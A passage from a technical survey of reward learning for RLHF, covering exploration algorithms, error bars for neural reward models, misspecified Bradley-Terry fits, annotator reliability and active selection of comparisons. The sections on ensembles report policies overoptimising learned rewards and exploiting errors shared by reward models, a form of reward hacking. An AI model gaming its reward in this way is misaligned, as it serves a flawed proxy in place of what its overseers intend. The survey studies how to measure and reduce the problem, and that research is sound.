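| After three iterations | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Average reward on held-out prompts | −2.33 | −2.09 | −2.03 |
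| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |
| Average length on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO comes first on all four quality measures, but its lead over XPO on held-out prompts is only 0.3 percentage points, and the published table has no standard errors. Its lead is larger on AlpacaEval, a public instruction-following benchmark, but the researchers had used that benchmark to choose the weight of the bonus.

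The experiments also drew both responses from the current policy instead of using the sampler from the theory, so no run had a fixed opponent. To save computation, the researchers dropped the part of the bonus that requires new responses from the policy being trained. The remaining part lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, which may explain the slightly longer answers. In the third iteration, the weight of the bonus was zero for both SE-POPO and XPO. The table therefore compares forms of the bonus in the first two iterations only, and replacing the sampler at intervals remains untested on a language model.

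A separate experiment with iterative DPO tested the choice of opponent more directly. One version drew both responses from the latest policy, and the other drew one of them from the initial model. After the third iteration, the first version beat the initial model 91.2% of the time and the second 89.4%. Their average rewards were further apart, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The published table swaps these two rewards, but only this order fits the main results and the discussion.) Training against the weak initial model produced a policy that reliably beat that model but improved little otherwise.

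### Comparing each policy with the one before it

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) give lower bounds for the earlier sampling schemes, using a single prompt with three possible responses. The bounds show that the exponential factor is inherent in those schemes and not just an artefact of the proofs.

The first example concerns VPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. If the best response does not appear in the first comparison (probability 4/9), the optimistic fit gives it the lowest possible reward and gives one of the others the highest. The next policy then produces the best response with probability below $e^{-R_{\max}/\beta}$, so new labels that could correct the mistake are unlikely. With probability at least 0.16, the loss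 stays above 0.5 for $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, which is about 11,000 when $R_{\max}/\beta = 10$. The delay comes from the range of rewards that the model allows, since the largest true gap is only 1.

In the second example, the other response always comes from the reference policy. The rewards are 0, $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max} - 2$, and the reference policy gives each of the two good responses a probability of $1/\kappa$. Here $\kappa$ measures how far the reference policy is from human preferences and is unrelated to the $\kappa$ used for bandits. Nearly every comparison is between a good response and the bad one, and the good one wins. With $R_{\max} = 10$, $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$, about 3% of runs have no label that could separate the two good responses in the first 10,000 rounds, and their loss stays at 0.38 throughout. Most runs include such a label sooner, so the example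 rules out a reliable guarantee but doesn't describe typical behaviour.

Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. It also measures the bonus relative to the previous policy, so it directs exploration toward the same differences that the next labels will make less uncertain.

| Method | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | Current policy | Current policy |
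| XPO, SELM | Current policy | Reference policy |
| SE-POPO, as analysed | Current policy | Result of the previous run |
| SE-POPO, as tested | Current policy | Current policy |
| Li and Yan | Current policy | Policy of the previous round |

The regret of this scheme under the KL-regularised objective is at most of order

$$\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta + 1)/(\beta + 2)}$$

times a polynomial in $R_{\max}$, $\log T$ and the number of possible responses. (A further constant, which does not grow with $T$, adds to this.) At $\beta = 0$ the exponent is 1/2, the usual rate. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.52, and at $\beta = 1$ it is 2/3, so halving the average loss then takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. Li and Yan conjecture that a slower rate is the unavoidable price of removing the exponential, but they have no proof. The greedy algorithm of Wu and colleagues is at the opposite extreme,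 with regret that grows only logarithmically in $T$ and a constant exponential in $1/\beta$.

Without a KL penalty, the bound implies that the number of rounds needed to reach a given average loss grows with the cube of $R_{\max}$, compared with the seventh power for SE-POPO. It also covers the losses during training, while SE-POPO's guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) addresses this second criterion, known as simple regret, for logistic bandits. However, Li and Yan's analysis covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts, and its bound grows with the length of that list. A language model can write so many different texts that the bound gives no usable figure.

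### A good policy with poorly known gaps

The guarantees of SE-POPO and of Li and Yan are about the quality of the policy and don't imply that the fitted reward is accurate on pairs with a large gap. If a good response has reward 10 and a bad one has reward 0, a policy can learn to avoid the bad one from a handful of labels, while the fitted gap could be 6 or 20. With $\beta = 1$ and equal probabilities under the reference policy, the bad response has probability 0.25% if the fitted gap is 6 and 0.005% if it is the correct 10, a difference of about 0.02 in average reward.

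The same error matters more in other uses of the reward. At $\beta = 5$, the bad response has a probability of 23% with a fitted gap of 6 and 12% with the correct gap. The size of the gap also matters if someone uses the scores to judge how much worse one mistake is than another, or adds them to other rewards.

Measuring a reward gap of 10 to within ±1 with 95% confidence takes about 85,000 direct comparisons. Adding three equally spaced intermediate responses and comparing each response with the next reduces the total to about 880. A sequence of improving policies may supply such responses, but SE-POPO does not ensure it, since one run can jump from a reward of 0 to one of 8. Direct comparisons of the two end points would also barely test whether the four smaller gaps add up to the full gap, because the better response should win more than 99.9% of the time whether the full gap is 8 or 10.

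## Error bars for neural reward models, and what they leave out (2023 to 2026)

The guaranteed ellipsoid does not apply to reward models whose features change during training. Its proof assumes that each label error $y_i - p_i$ averages zero given the feature difference $D_i$, which fails if training has picked the features because they fit the labels. Suppose 100 labels are fair coin tosses and, in every pair, each of 1,000 candidate features is larger by 1 for one response chosen at random. The feature that agrees best with the labels will agree with about 66 of them. Fitting its coefficient as if the feature had been chosen in advance gives 0.66, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.08, although the true coefficient is zero.

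The curvature of the loss is a problem too. With 7 billion weights and 100,000 comparisons, the information matrix has rank at most 100,000, so the loss is flat in almost every direction. The loss is also not convex in the weights. Very different weights can fit the labels equally well, and the curvature around one solution gives no information about the others.

### Freezing the features, or linearising the network

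The simplest substitute freezes the network after training and treats only the last layer as uncertain. It starts from a normal prior with mean zero and precision $\tau$ for each of the $d$ last-layer weights. Near its peak the log-posterior is roughly a parabola, and the Laplace approximation replaces it by that parabola:

$$\theta \mid \text{labels} \;\approx\; \mathcal{N}\big(\hat\theta,\; H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_i(1 - \hat p_i)\,D_iD_i^{\top} + \tau I.$$

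$H$ is $n$ times the information matrix plus the prior precision, and the standard error of any reward gap is $\sqrt{D^{\top}H^{-1}D}$. Computing $H$ takes one pass over the labelled pairs. Once $H$ is inverted, each new response requires one run of the network and, according to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), a matrix-vector product of order $d^2$. $H$ has about 17 million entries for 4,096 features, but would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model.

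For example, a dataset might have 1,000 comparisons between nearly equal responses. The responses differ by 1 in the first feature in 900 comparisons, by 1 in the second in 100, and never in the third.

| Feature | Standard error, $\tau = 1$ | Standard error, $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Third | 1.00 | 3.16 |

The error bar for the third feature is just the prior, and more labels of this kind do not change it. The problem is worse for a property that the frozen features do not capture at all. If they do not encode whether a citation is genuine, two answers that differ only in this have $D = 0$, and the method reports a gap of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

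*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) goes further into the network. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Let $w$ be the entries of these matrices, $\hat w$ their fitted values and $g(x, y)$ the gradient of the reward with respect to $w$. The linearised Laplace approximation sets

$$r_w(x, y) \approx r_{\hat w}(x, y) + g(x, y)^{\top}(w - \hat w),$$

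so that $g$ takes the place of $\phi$ in the formula for $H$. The result is a normal distribution for the reward of each response, centred on the fitted value, and the method turns its spread into a penalty. All of this happens after ordinary training, so it still ignores other settings of the weights that would have fitted equally well.

### Ensembles and epistemic networks

Engineers can search for those other settings directly by training an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting values, the order of the data or the labels they see. They treat disagreement among the models as uncertainty. Only disagreement about reward gaps counts, because each model's scores have their own arbitrary offset.

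Disagreement between ensemble members does not always estimate the standard error. If the features are frozen and the penalised loss is fully minimised, every random start ends at the same parameters, so the members agree exactly, even with only ten labels. The bootstrap fixes this by fitting each member to a new set of $n$ labels, drawn with replacement from the original $n$. If A won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the reward gaps fitted to the redrawn sets have a standard deviation of about 0.23, which matches the earlier formula.

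The spread among ensemble members does not reveal errors that all members share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a common part with standard deviation 1 and an individual part with standard deviation 0.5. The standard deviation across members is then about 0.5, but their average has a typical error of 1.02 with five members and 1.00 with 100.

Epistemic neural networks, which Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2021, aim for the same information at a lower cost. Besides the text, the network receives a random index $z$, and training teaches it to fit the labels for every $z$. Where the labels leave the reward open, the output should vary with $z$. An ensemble is the special case in which $z$ picks a member. The last-layer approximation is another, with $z$ drawn from a standard normal distribution:

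$$r(x, y, z) = \hat\theta^{\top}\phi(x, y) + z^{\top}H^{-1/2}\phi(x, y).$$

The variance over $z$ of the gap between two responses is $D^{\top}H^{-1}D$, as before. Both responses have to use the same $z$, because errors that they share then cancel in the gap. In the nonlinear case a fixed random network usually adds its own output to keep the indices apart where there are no data, so the error bar there again reflects a prior. (Researchers at Google DeepMind have used such a network to decide which responses labellers should compare.)

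### Early tests against overoptimisation

The first large experiments on ensembles tested whether they could stop the true reward from falling as a policy maximises the learned one, not whether their spread was accurate. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) measured the true reward with a separate "gold" reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done. They compared three ways to combine the members' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the preference labels.

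The best-of-$m$ experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. Selecting answers by the lowest score or with the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, while selecting by the mean did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. Both rules matched or beat a single reward model at every strength of that penalty. The main curves come from reward models with 44 million parameters, which makes this a historical result, although the findings held for the other sizes tested.

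*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate networks with one network that has three linear heads. The learned reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model 6.7 billion. Over 15 passes of reinforcement learning, averaged over three seeds, the gold reward showed the usual rise and fall with an ordinary reward model, and using three heads reduced this overoptimisation. The heads take much less compute than a full ensemble, but they share all their features, so an error in the features affects all three.

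Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined such shared errors. They compared ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. Both kinds beat a single reward model, and separate pretraining generalised better, presumably because those members have less in common. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all members made similar mistakes on some kinds of response and the policy exploited them. As in the calculation above, the common error has no effect on the spread.

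### Are the error bars calibrated?

A 95% interval is calibrated if it contains the true value 95% of the time. Nobody can observe the true reward behind human choices, so most evaluations check something other than whether the interval contains it.

*WildReward* (2026) tests whether its reward model's confidence in predicted choices matches its accuracy. It converts the score difference $\Delta$ between two responses into a confidence $s(a\Delta + b)$ and fits $a$ and $b$ on half of a benchmark. On the other half, it checks whether, for example, choices made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and it finds good agreement. The model is trained by ordinal regression instead of a Bradley-Terry loss, and fitting $a$ and $b$ is enough to correct a scale that is wrong by the same factor everywhere. The test does not include error bars on the reward.

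*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several reward model designs that each predict a win probability with an upper and a lower bound. The base models have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and some of them had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The evaluation sorts pairs into bins and compares the predictions with the actual share of wins in each bin. An upper bound passes if it consistently lies above that share. Two designs needed so much computation that the paper tests them only on base models with up to 4 billion parameters.

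Passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient. Bounds of 0 and 1 on the win probability always pass, though they are uninformative. Averaging over a bin also hides errors that cancel. If a model predicts a win probability of 0.73 for every pair in a bin, but the true probability is 0.88 for half of the pairs and 0.58 for the other half, the bin looks perfectly calibrated because the true probabilities average 0.73. Yet the model puts every reward gap at 1, when half of the gaps are 2.0 and the other half are 0.3.

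Process reward models score each step of a mathematical solution by the probability that the model writing it will reach the right answer from there, which can be measured. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) compared these scores with the true success probabilities and found that they were consistently too high, especially when a weak model wrote the solution. Recalibration largely removed the bias, which arose because the same score was used for models of very different strength. Process reward scores are not Bradley-Terry rewards, but the same problem applies to both.

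Preference labels can spoil calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* objects that the Bradley-Terry loss treats preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same hard label, and recommends the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probability. The objection applies more to the labels than to the loss. If 100 separate people vote on the first pair and 51 choose the first response, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers 0.51, as it does when given 0.51 as a soft label. The information is lost when the majority's choice replaces the individual votes, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes as common in deployed systems. Both pairs then have the same label, and no scoring rule can distinguish them.

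*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists designs that separate noise in the labels from uncertainty about the reward, and credits them with better accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. However, accuracy does not measure whether an error bar has the right width.

### A convergence rate for networks on embeddings

Theory offers a guarantee for one intermediate case, a neural network on top of fixed embeddings. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* proves that, up to logarithms and a factor for the depth of the network, the squared error of the predicted win probability shrinks like

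$$n^{-\frac{(1+a)\nu}{(1+a)\nu + d}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the embedding, $\nu$ measures how smooth the true reward is (roughly, how many bounded derivatives it has), and $a$, between 0 and 1, describes how rare lopsided comparisons are. At $a = 1$, the share of pairs in which one response has a probability of winning below $t$ must be at most proportional to $t$.

The other conditions are that the network's weights lie between −1 and 1 and most are zero, that its depth and number of non-zero weights grow with $n$ at prescribed rates, and that training ends close to the global minimum of the loss. The same network scores both responses. Treating the pair as one long input would replace $d$ with $2d$.

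The rate is very slow for embeddings of realistic size. With $d = 768$, $\nu = 2$ and $a = 1$, the exponent is 0.005, and halving the bound takes about $10^{58}$ times as many labels. With $d = 4$, it would take four times as many. The bound covers the worst case over all smooth rewards, and real rewards are evidently easier to learn, since Pukdee and colleagues reached 82% accuracy with a linear layer on frozen embeddings and 10,000 comparisons. The theorem shows that the method converges, but its constants are unknown, so it gives no usable error bar. Converting win probabilities into reward gaps also divides the error by another factor of $p(1-p)$.

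### When no Bradley-Terry reward is correct

Every result so far assumes that some reward reproduces the true choice probabilities. If none does, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges, and the question is to what. For a pair with true win probability $q$ and fitted probability $p$, the expected loss is

$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) = \text{entropy of } q \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

Because the entropy does not depend on the reward, fitting with unlimited labels minimises the KL divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often labellers compare them. Pukdee and colleagues call the result a projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley-Terry family.

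If each response has its own free reward, setting the derivatives to zero shows what the projection preserves. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that for every response $y$

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[s\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the sampling policy. This is Zermelo's equation with averages in place of counts. The fitted reward gets the average win rate of each response against the sampler right, even if it gets every single pair wrong. It also ranks the responses by that win rate, which makes it a version of the Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule.

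Their Theorem 2 follows quickly. Suppose the fit is wrong about the pair $y$ and $y'$, and a new policy generates $y'$ more often and reduces the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. The mismatch on this pair then has more weight in the average win rate of $y$, so the old reward no longer satisfies the equation and the fitted reward must change, even though nobody's preferences have.

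Munos and colleagues give an example with three people, each with consistent tastes, whose rankings are, in the notation used here, C–A–B, B–C–A and A–B–C. A person drawn at random prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3 and C to A with probability 2/3. The log-odds are 0.69 in each case, but three Bradley-Terry gaps around a cycle must sum to zero. Solving the equation above for different samplers gives the following limits.

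| Sampling policy | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap C–A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-odds | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each response a third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A 80%, B and C 10% each | 0.48 | −0.96 | 0.48 |
| B 80%, A and C 10% each | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.96 |
| C 80%, A and B 10% each | −0.96 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If the policy mostly produces A, comparisons with A dominate the fit. C usually beats A and A usually beats B, so the model scores C highest and B lowest, even though B usually beats C in direct comparisons. A training loop that always moved to the top-scoring response and then collected new labels would go from A to C, then to B, then back to A.

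More labels make the fit more precise around the wrong value. The next table shows the 95% interval for the gap between B and C, where $n$ counts only comparisons of two different responses.

| Sampling policy | $n$ = 1,000 | $n$ = 10,000 | $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 ± 0.18 | 0 ± 0.055 | 0 ± 0.006 |
| Mostly A | −0.96 ± 0.25 | −0.96 ± 0.080 | −0.96 ± 0.008 |
| Mostly B | 0.48 ± 0.18 | 0.48 ± 0.057 | 0.48 ± 0.006 |

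No row contains 0.69 at any of these sample sizes, and the rows exclude each other.

Adding paraphrases to the candidate answers has the same effect on the fit as changing the sampler. With eight wordings of A and one each of B and C, the fit behaves as if the policy wrote A 80% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a weakness inherited from the Borda count, and one that is likely to arise with language models because they produce many variants of the same answer.

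Small changes in the mix of labellers can also matter. In a second example by Munos and colleagues, three types of people again create a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others, with a share of $1/3 - \varepsilon$. Under a uniform sampler, the fitted reward gap between the best and worst responses is about $2\varepsilon$, so it changes sign with $\varepsilon$. A policy that maximises reward without a KL penalty then switches from one response to the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, establishing the sign would take about 77,000 labels. With a KL penalty the policy changes less, since a gap of 0.02 at $\beta = 1$ changes the odds between two responses by only 2%.

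### Standard errors that allow for a wrong model

The limit of the fit is a well-defined target, and one can put a valid interval around it. Let $\theta^{\dagger}$ be the parameters of the projection and $p_i$ the win probabilities they imply. A result that the econometrician Halbert White published in 1982 gives, for independent comparisons,

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta - \theta^{\dagger}) \to \mathcal{N}\big(0,\; S^{-1}VS^{-1}\big), \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)DD^{\top}\big], \quad V = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - p)^2DD^{\top}\big].$$

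This is the sandwich covariance, which also corrected the standard errors for rankings split into pairs. If the model is correct, $V$ equals the information matrix $S$ and the formula reduces to $S^{-1}$. To compute it, one replaces both expectations with averages over the data, evaluated at the fitted parameters.

The intervals in the last table use this sandwich formula, which corrects an interval's width but does not move its centre. For the policy that mostly writes A, it gives ±0.080 at 10,000 labels, while the ordinary formula gives ±0.076. This difference is small compared with the distance from −0.96 to 0.69.

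It makes a larger difference when labels from the same annotator depend on each other. One then adds up the gradients of each annotator's labels before forming the squares in $V$. If 100 annotators judge ten similar pairs each, and each gives the same answer every time, the 1,000 labels carry only as much information as 100 independent labels, and the correct standard error is 3.2 times the one calculated by assuming that all 1,000 are independent.

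Pukdee and colleagues tested the convergence in a simulation. They perturbed a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the projection the same. They then trained a small neural network on both the original and the perturbed preferences.

| Comparisons | Reward error, correct model | Reward error, perturbed | Probability error, correct model | Probability error, perturbed |
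|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The reward approaches the projection equally well in both cases. The predicted choices still contain an error that the labels cannot remove, so the error bar on the reward can shrink while the predictions remain wrong.

They also give a condition under which the problem does not arise. Suppose winners come from a distribution $p_{+}$ and losers independently from another, $p_{-}$. The odds that $y$ is the winner of the pair $y, y'$ are then

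$$\frac{p_{+}(y)\,p_{-}(y')}{p_{+}(y')\,p_{-}(y)},$$

which is a ratio of one factor per response, exactly the Bradley-Terry form with reward $\log(p_{+}/p_{-})$. Datasets in which somebody produced the better answer by editing the worse one violate the independence strongly. The condition guarantees a consistent score, though not one that measures quality: if winners come from one language model and losers from another, the reward estimates how much more often the first model writes a given text.

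The source of the pairs also matters on real data. Pukdee and colleagues fitted the same linear reward model to 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested all four fits on UltraFeedback prompts. Accuracy was 82% with UltraFeedback as the training set, 78% with SHP, 75% with PKU-SafeRLHF and 74% with HH-RLHF. They attribute the differences to the size of the reward gaps and to how well each dataset covers the test comparisons. The datasets also differ in who or what labelled them, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the sampler.

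### Annotators who differ in reliability

Misspecification can arise even if all annotators share one reward and each follows the Bradley-Terry model. If responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and −1, and half of the annotators answer at random, the pooled annotators prefer A to B with probability 0.62 and A to C with probability 0.69. In log-odds, A and B are 0.47 apart, as are B and C. A single Bradley-Terry model would therefore put A and C 0.94 apart, but they are 0.80 apart.

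Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model the difference between annotators explicitly. An annotator with characteristics $u$, such as age or familiarity with language models, prefers the first response with probability

$$s\big(k(u)\,\theta^{\top}D\big), \qquad k(u) = k_0(u) + \omega^{\top}\psi(u).$$

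The factor $k(u)$ is the annotator's reliability. When it is zero, the choices are random, and when it is negative, the annotator tends to pick the worse response. The functions $k_0$ and $\psi$ are known, while $\theta$ and $\omega$ must be estimated from the data. Without the fixed part $k_0$, doubling every reliability and halving every reward would leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

The loss is convex in $\theta$ for given $\omega$ and in $\omega$ for given $\theta$, but not in both together. Their algorithm therefore takes gradient steps in the two sets of parameters by turns. If it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets interact only weakly, its output has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate. The information that remains about the reward parameters is

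$$\tilde I = I_{\theta\theta} - I_{\theta\omega}\,I_{\omega\omega}^{-1}\,I_{\omega\theta},$$

where the four matrices are the blocks of the joint information matrix. The subtracted term is the price of not knowing the reliabilities.

Having to estimate annotators' reliability can increase the standard error of the reward gap. Suppose two groups of annotators each supply half of the labels on a pair with a gap of 1. Both groups have a reliability of 1, but only the first group's is known, and it is fixed to set the unit. The second group's votes determine only the product of its reliability and the gap, so they add no information about the gap. The standard error after 1,000 labels is therefore 0.10, compared with 0.071 if both reliabilities were known. With more than one pair, the second group's votes still help to determine the ratios between gaps.

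Liu, Lu and Sun ran simulations with three reward parameters and two reliability parameters. They measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true values of the parameters and of the rewards for four particular responses. The parameter results come from 2,000 repetitions.

| Labels | 200 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage for the parameters | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| Coverage for the four rewards | 91.7% to 94.3% | 92.2% to 92.3% | 94.9% to 95.3% |
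| Average length, parameters | 2.55 | 1.64 | 1.26 |

At 200 labels, the worst of the reward intervals misses the true reward 8.3% of the time instead of 5%. Even with only five unknowns, 600 labels are just enough to give every interval accurate coverage. The intervals are still too wide to be informative, because for each of the four responses the average half-width is larger than the absolute value of the true reward.

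Their application to real data is far more demanding, with 2,048 features and about 34,000 training comparisons from a dataset with 1,500 annotators. The theory assumes that the number of features stays fixed as $n$ grows and that all labels are independent, although each annotator supplied about 28 of the dataset's comparisons on average.

Some of the resulting intervals look implausibly narrow. For example, the published interval for the reliability coefficient of annotators aged 35 to 44 runs from 0.183 to 0.192. Each label adds at most a quarter of the squared reward gap to the information about this coefficient, so an interval this narrow would need typical gaps above 4, even if every annotator belonged to that age group. The two example gaps in the paper are 0.02 and 1.5.

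The intervals for reward gaps have the opposite problem. Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of the two estimated rewards, reasoning that different language models wrote the responses independently. But both rewards depend on the same $\hat\theta$, so their errors are correlated, and the correct variance is $D^{\top}\tilde I^{-1}D/n$. Suppose the responses have features $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the two parameters have independent standard errors of 1 and 0.1. The gap depends only on the second parameter, so its standard error is 0.1, but adding the variances of the two rewards gives a standard error of 1.4.

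They also used the uncertainty to select answers. For each of 805 prompts, they generated up to 128 answers and picked either the one with the highest estimated reward or, more cautiously, the one with the highest lower limit on the reward. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers. The cautious option did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered different selection rules and numbers of answers. Under the plain selection rule, its advantage was 0.7% to 2.2%, but the published table has no standard errors.

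Between 40 and 128 answers, however, the scores of the plain rule's choices and the cautious rule's choices each fell by 17%.

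## Choosing which responses to compare (2023 to 2026)

Generating a response costs much less than having someone judge it. Sixteen responses to each of 1,000 prompts give 120,000 possible pairs, usually far more than anyone can afford to label. If pairs are drawn at random from one policy, the covariance of that policy's features determines what can be learned from the labels. Choosing pairs deliberately can yield more information, and the design problem is to choose those that shrink the confidence region most for a fixed number of labels.

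The volume of the confidence ellipsoid is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. A D-optimal design (D for determinant) maximizes this determinant. The information matrix contains the factors $p(1-p)$, which depend on the unknown reward, so many methods treat them as constant. The matrix is then proportional to the design covariance, which can be computed before collecting any labels.

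Let $q_k$ be the share of labels that goes to candidate pair $k$, with feature difference $D_k$. The design covariance is then $\Sigma = \sum_k q_k D_kD_k^{\top}$, and the squared width of the interval for a candidate's reward gap is proportional to $D_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}D_k$. A theorem that Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows that the D-optimal shares also make the widest of these intervals as narrow as possible, and that at the optimum

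$$\max_k\; D_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}D_k = d.$$

No design can bring the maximum below $d$, because this quantity averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$ over the labelled pairs whatever the shares are. In the earlier example, where 90% of pairs differ in one feature and 10% in the other, the maximum is 10. An equal split lowers it to 2, so the same worst-case interval requires only a fifth as many labels. D-optimal shares also keep the coverage factor of Zhu and colleagues at or below $\sqrt d$ for every policy that chooses among the candidate responses, if the baseline does too.

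### One selection step by hand

Labels can also be collected one at a time, each on the pair whose reward gap currently has the widest interval. With $H$ for the total information so far plus a regularisation term, the standard error of a gap is $\sqrt{D^{\top}H^{-1}D}$. One more label on a pair changes the determinant to

$$\det\big(H + p(1-p)\,DD^{\top}\big) = \det(H)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,D^{\top}H^{-1}D\big).$$

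The pair with the widest interval can differ from the pair that increases the determinant most, because $p(1-p)$ varies between pairs. If it were constant, both rules would choose the same pair. Another rule chooses the pair whose win probability has the largest standard error, which is about $p(1-p)\sqrt{D^{\top}H^{-1}D}$.

Suppose there are two features, the fitted parameters are $(0, 2)$, and

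$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the determinant is 20. Three pairs are available.

| $D$ | Fitted gap | $p(1-p)$ | Standard error of the gap | Determinant after one label | Standard error of the win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 20.5 | **0.079** |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0.105 | 0.71 | **21.05** | 0.074 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 0.018 | **1.41** | 20.7 | 0.025 |

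Each rule picks a different pair. The pair $(0, 2)$ has the widest interval, but its outcome is so predictable that labeling it lowers its standard error only from 1.414 to 1.390. Labeling $(0, 1)$ instead lowers the standard error of $(0, 2)$ to 1.378. The rule based on win probabilities chooses $(1, 0)$ because its outcome is the hardest to predict, although its gap is already the best known of the three.

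### Active Preference Optimization

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, use the widest-interval rule to choose prompts as well as responses. Their algorithm, APO, repeats four steps:

1. Fit the MLE to all labels so far.
2. Compute $H$ at the fitted parameters.
3. Search all prompts and all pairs of responses for the largest $D^{\top}H^{-1}D$.
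4. Ask for a label on that pair.

After $n$ labels it averages the $n$ fitted parameter vectors and, for each prompt, picks the response with the highest reward under the average. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the loss on the worst prompt is then at most

$$B^{3/2}\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma\,n}},$$

where $B$ limits the length of $\theta$ and $\gamma$ is the worst-case curvature. The proof relies on the selection rule. In every round, no gap has a wider interval than the one that gets a label, so bounding the widths of the labelled pairs bounds all the others. And those widths cannot stay large, because each label shrinks the ellipsoid along its own direction. The sum of their squares over $n$ rounds grows only like $d\log n$.

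The pairs depend on earlier labels, so Das and colleagues start from the likelihood-based confidence region of Lee, Yun and Jun. They believe the factor $1/\sqrt\gamma$ is unavoidable when loss is measured in reward.

They also prove that choosing prompts uniformly at random can fail. Their example has $N$ prompts with two responses each. The better response differs from the worse by $D = (1, 0)$ on the first $N - 1$ prompts and by $D = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ on the last. The true parameter is $\theta^{*} = \alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which gives a reward gap of $\alpha/2$ on every prompt. If a small random sample misses the last prompt and the better response wins every comparison, the MLE of length at most $\alpha$ is $(\alpha, 0)$. This estimate gives a gap of $-\alpha/2$ on the last prompt, so the policy picks the wrong response there.

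With $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$, $N = 10{,}000$ and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time, and the loss on the odd prompt is 9.2 units of reward. The widest-interval rule would choose that prompt by its second label, and one win for the better response on each kind of prompt makes the MLE exactly $\theta^{*}$. But the theorem considers only the loss on the worst prompt. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss from uniform sampling is 0.0009, so the example shows a risk for rare kinds of prompt but is little evidence about average quality.

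For language models, Das and colleagues simplified the method by dropping the factors $p(1-p)$ and choosing a whole batch at once from the same matrix. A batch chosen this way can contain many near-copies of one informative pair. On film reviews, using GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, a reward model trained on the 5% of 5,000 pairs that APO chose was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. On Anthropic's dialogue data with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy trained with APO beat the one trained on random pairs 60 to 40. The researchers had deliberately weighted that training set towards pairs with small reward gaps, where they expected random selection to do badly.

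### Designs fixed before the first label

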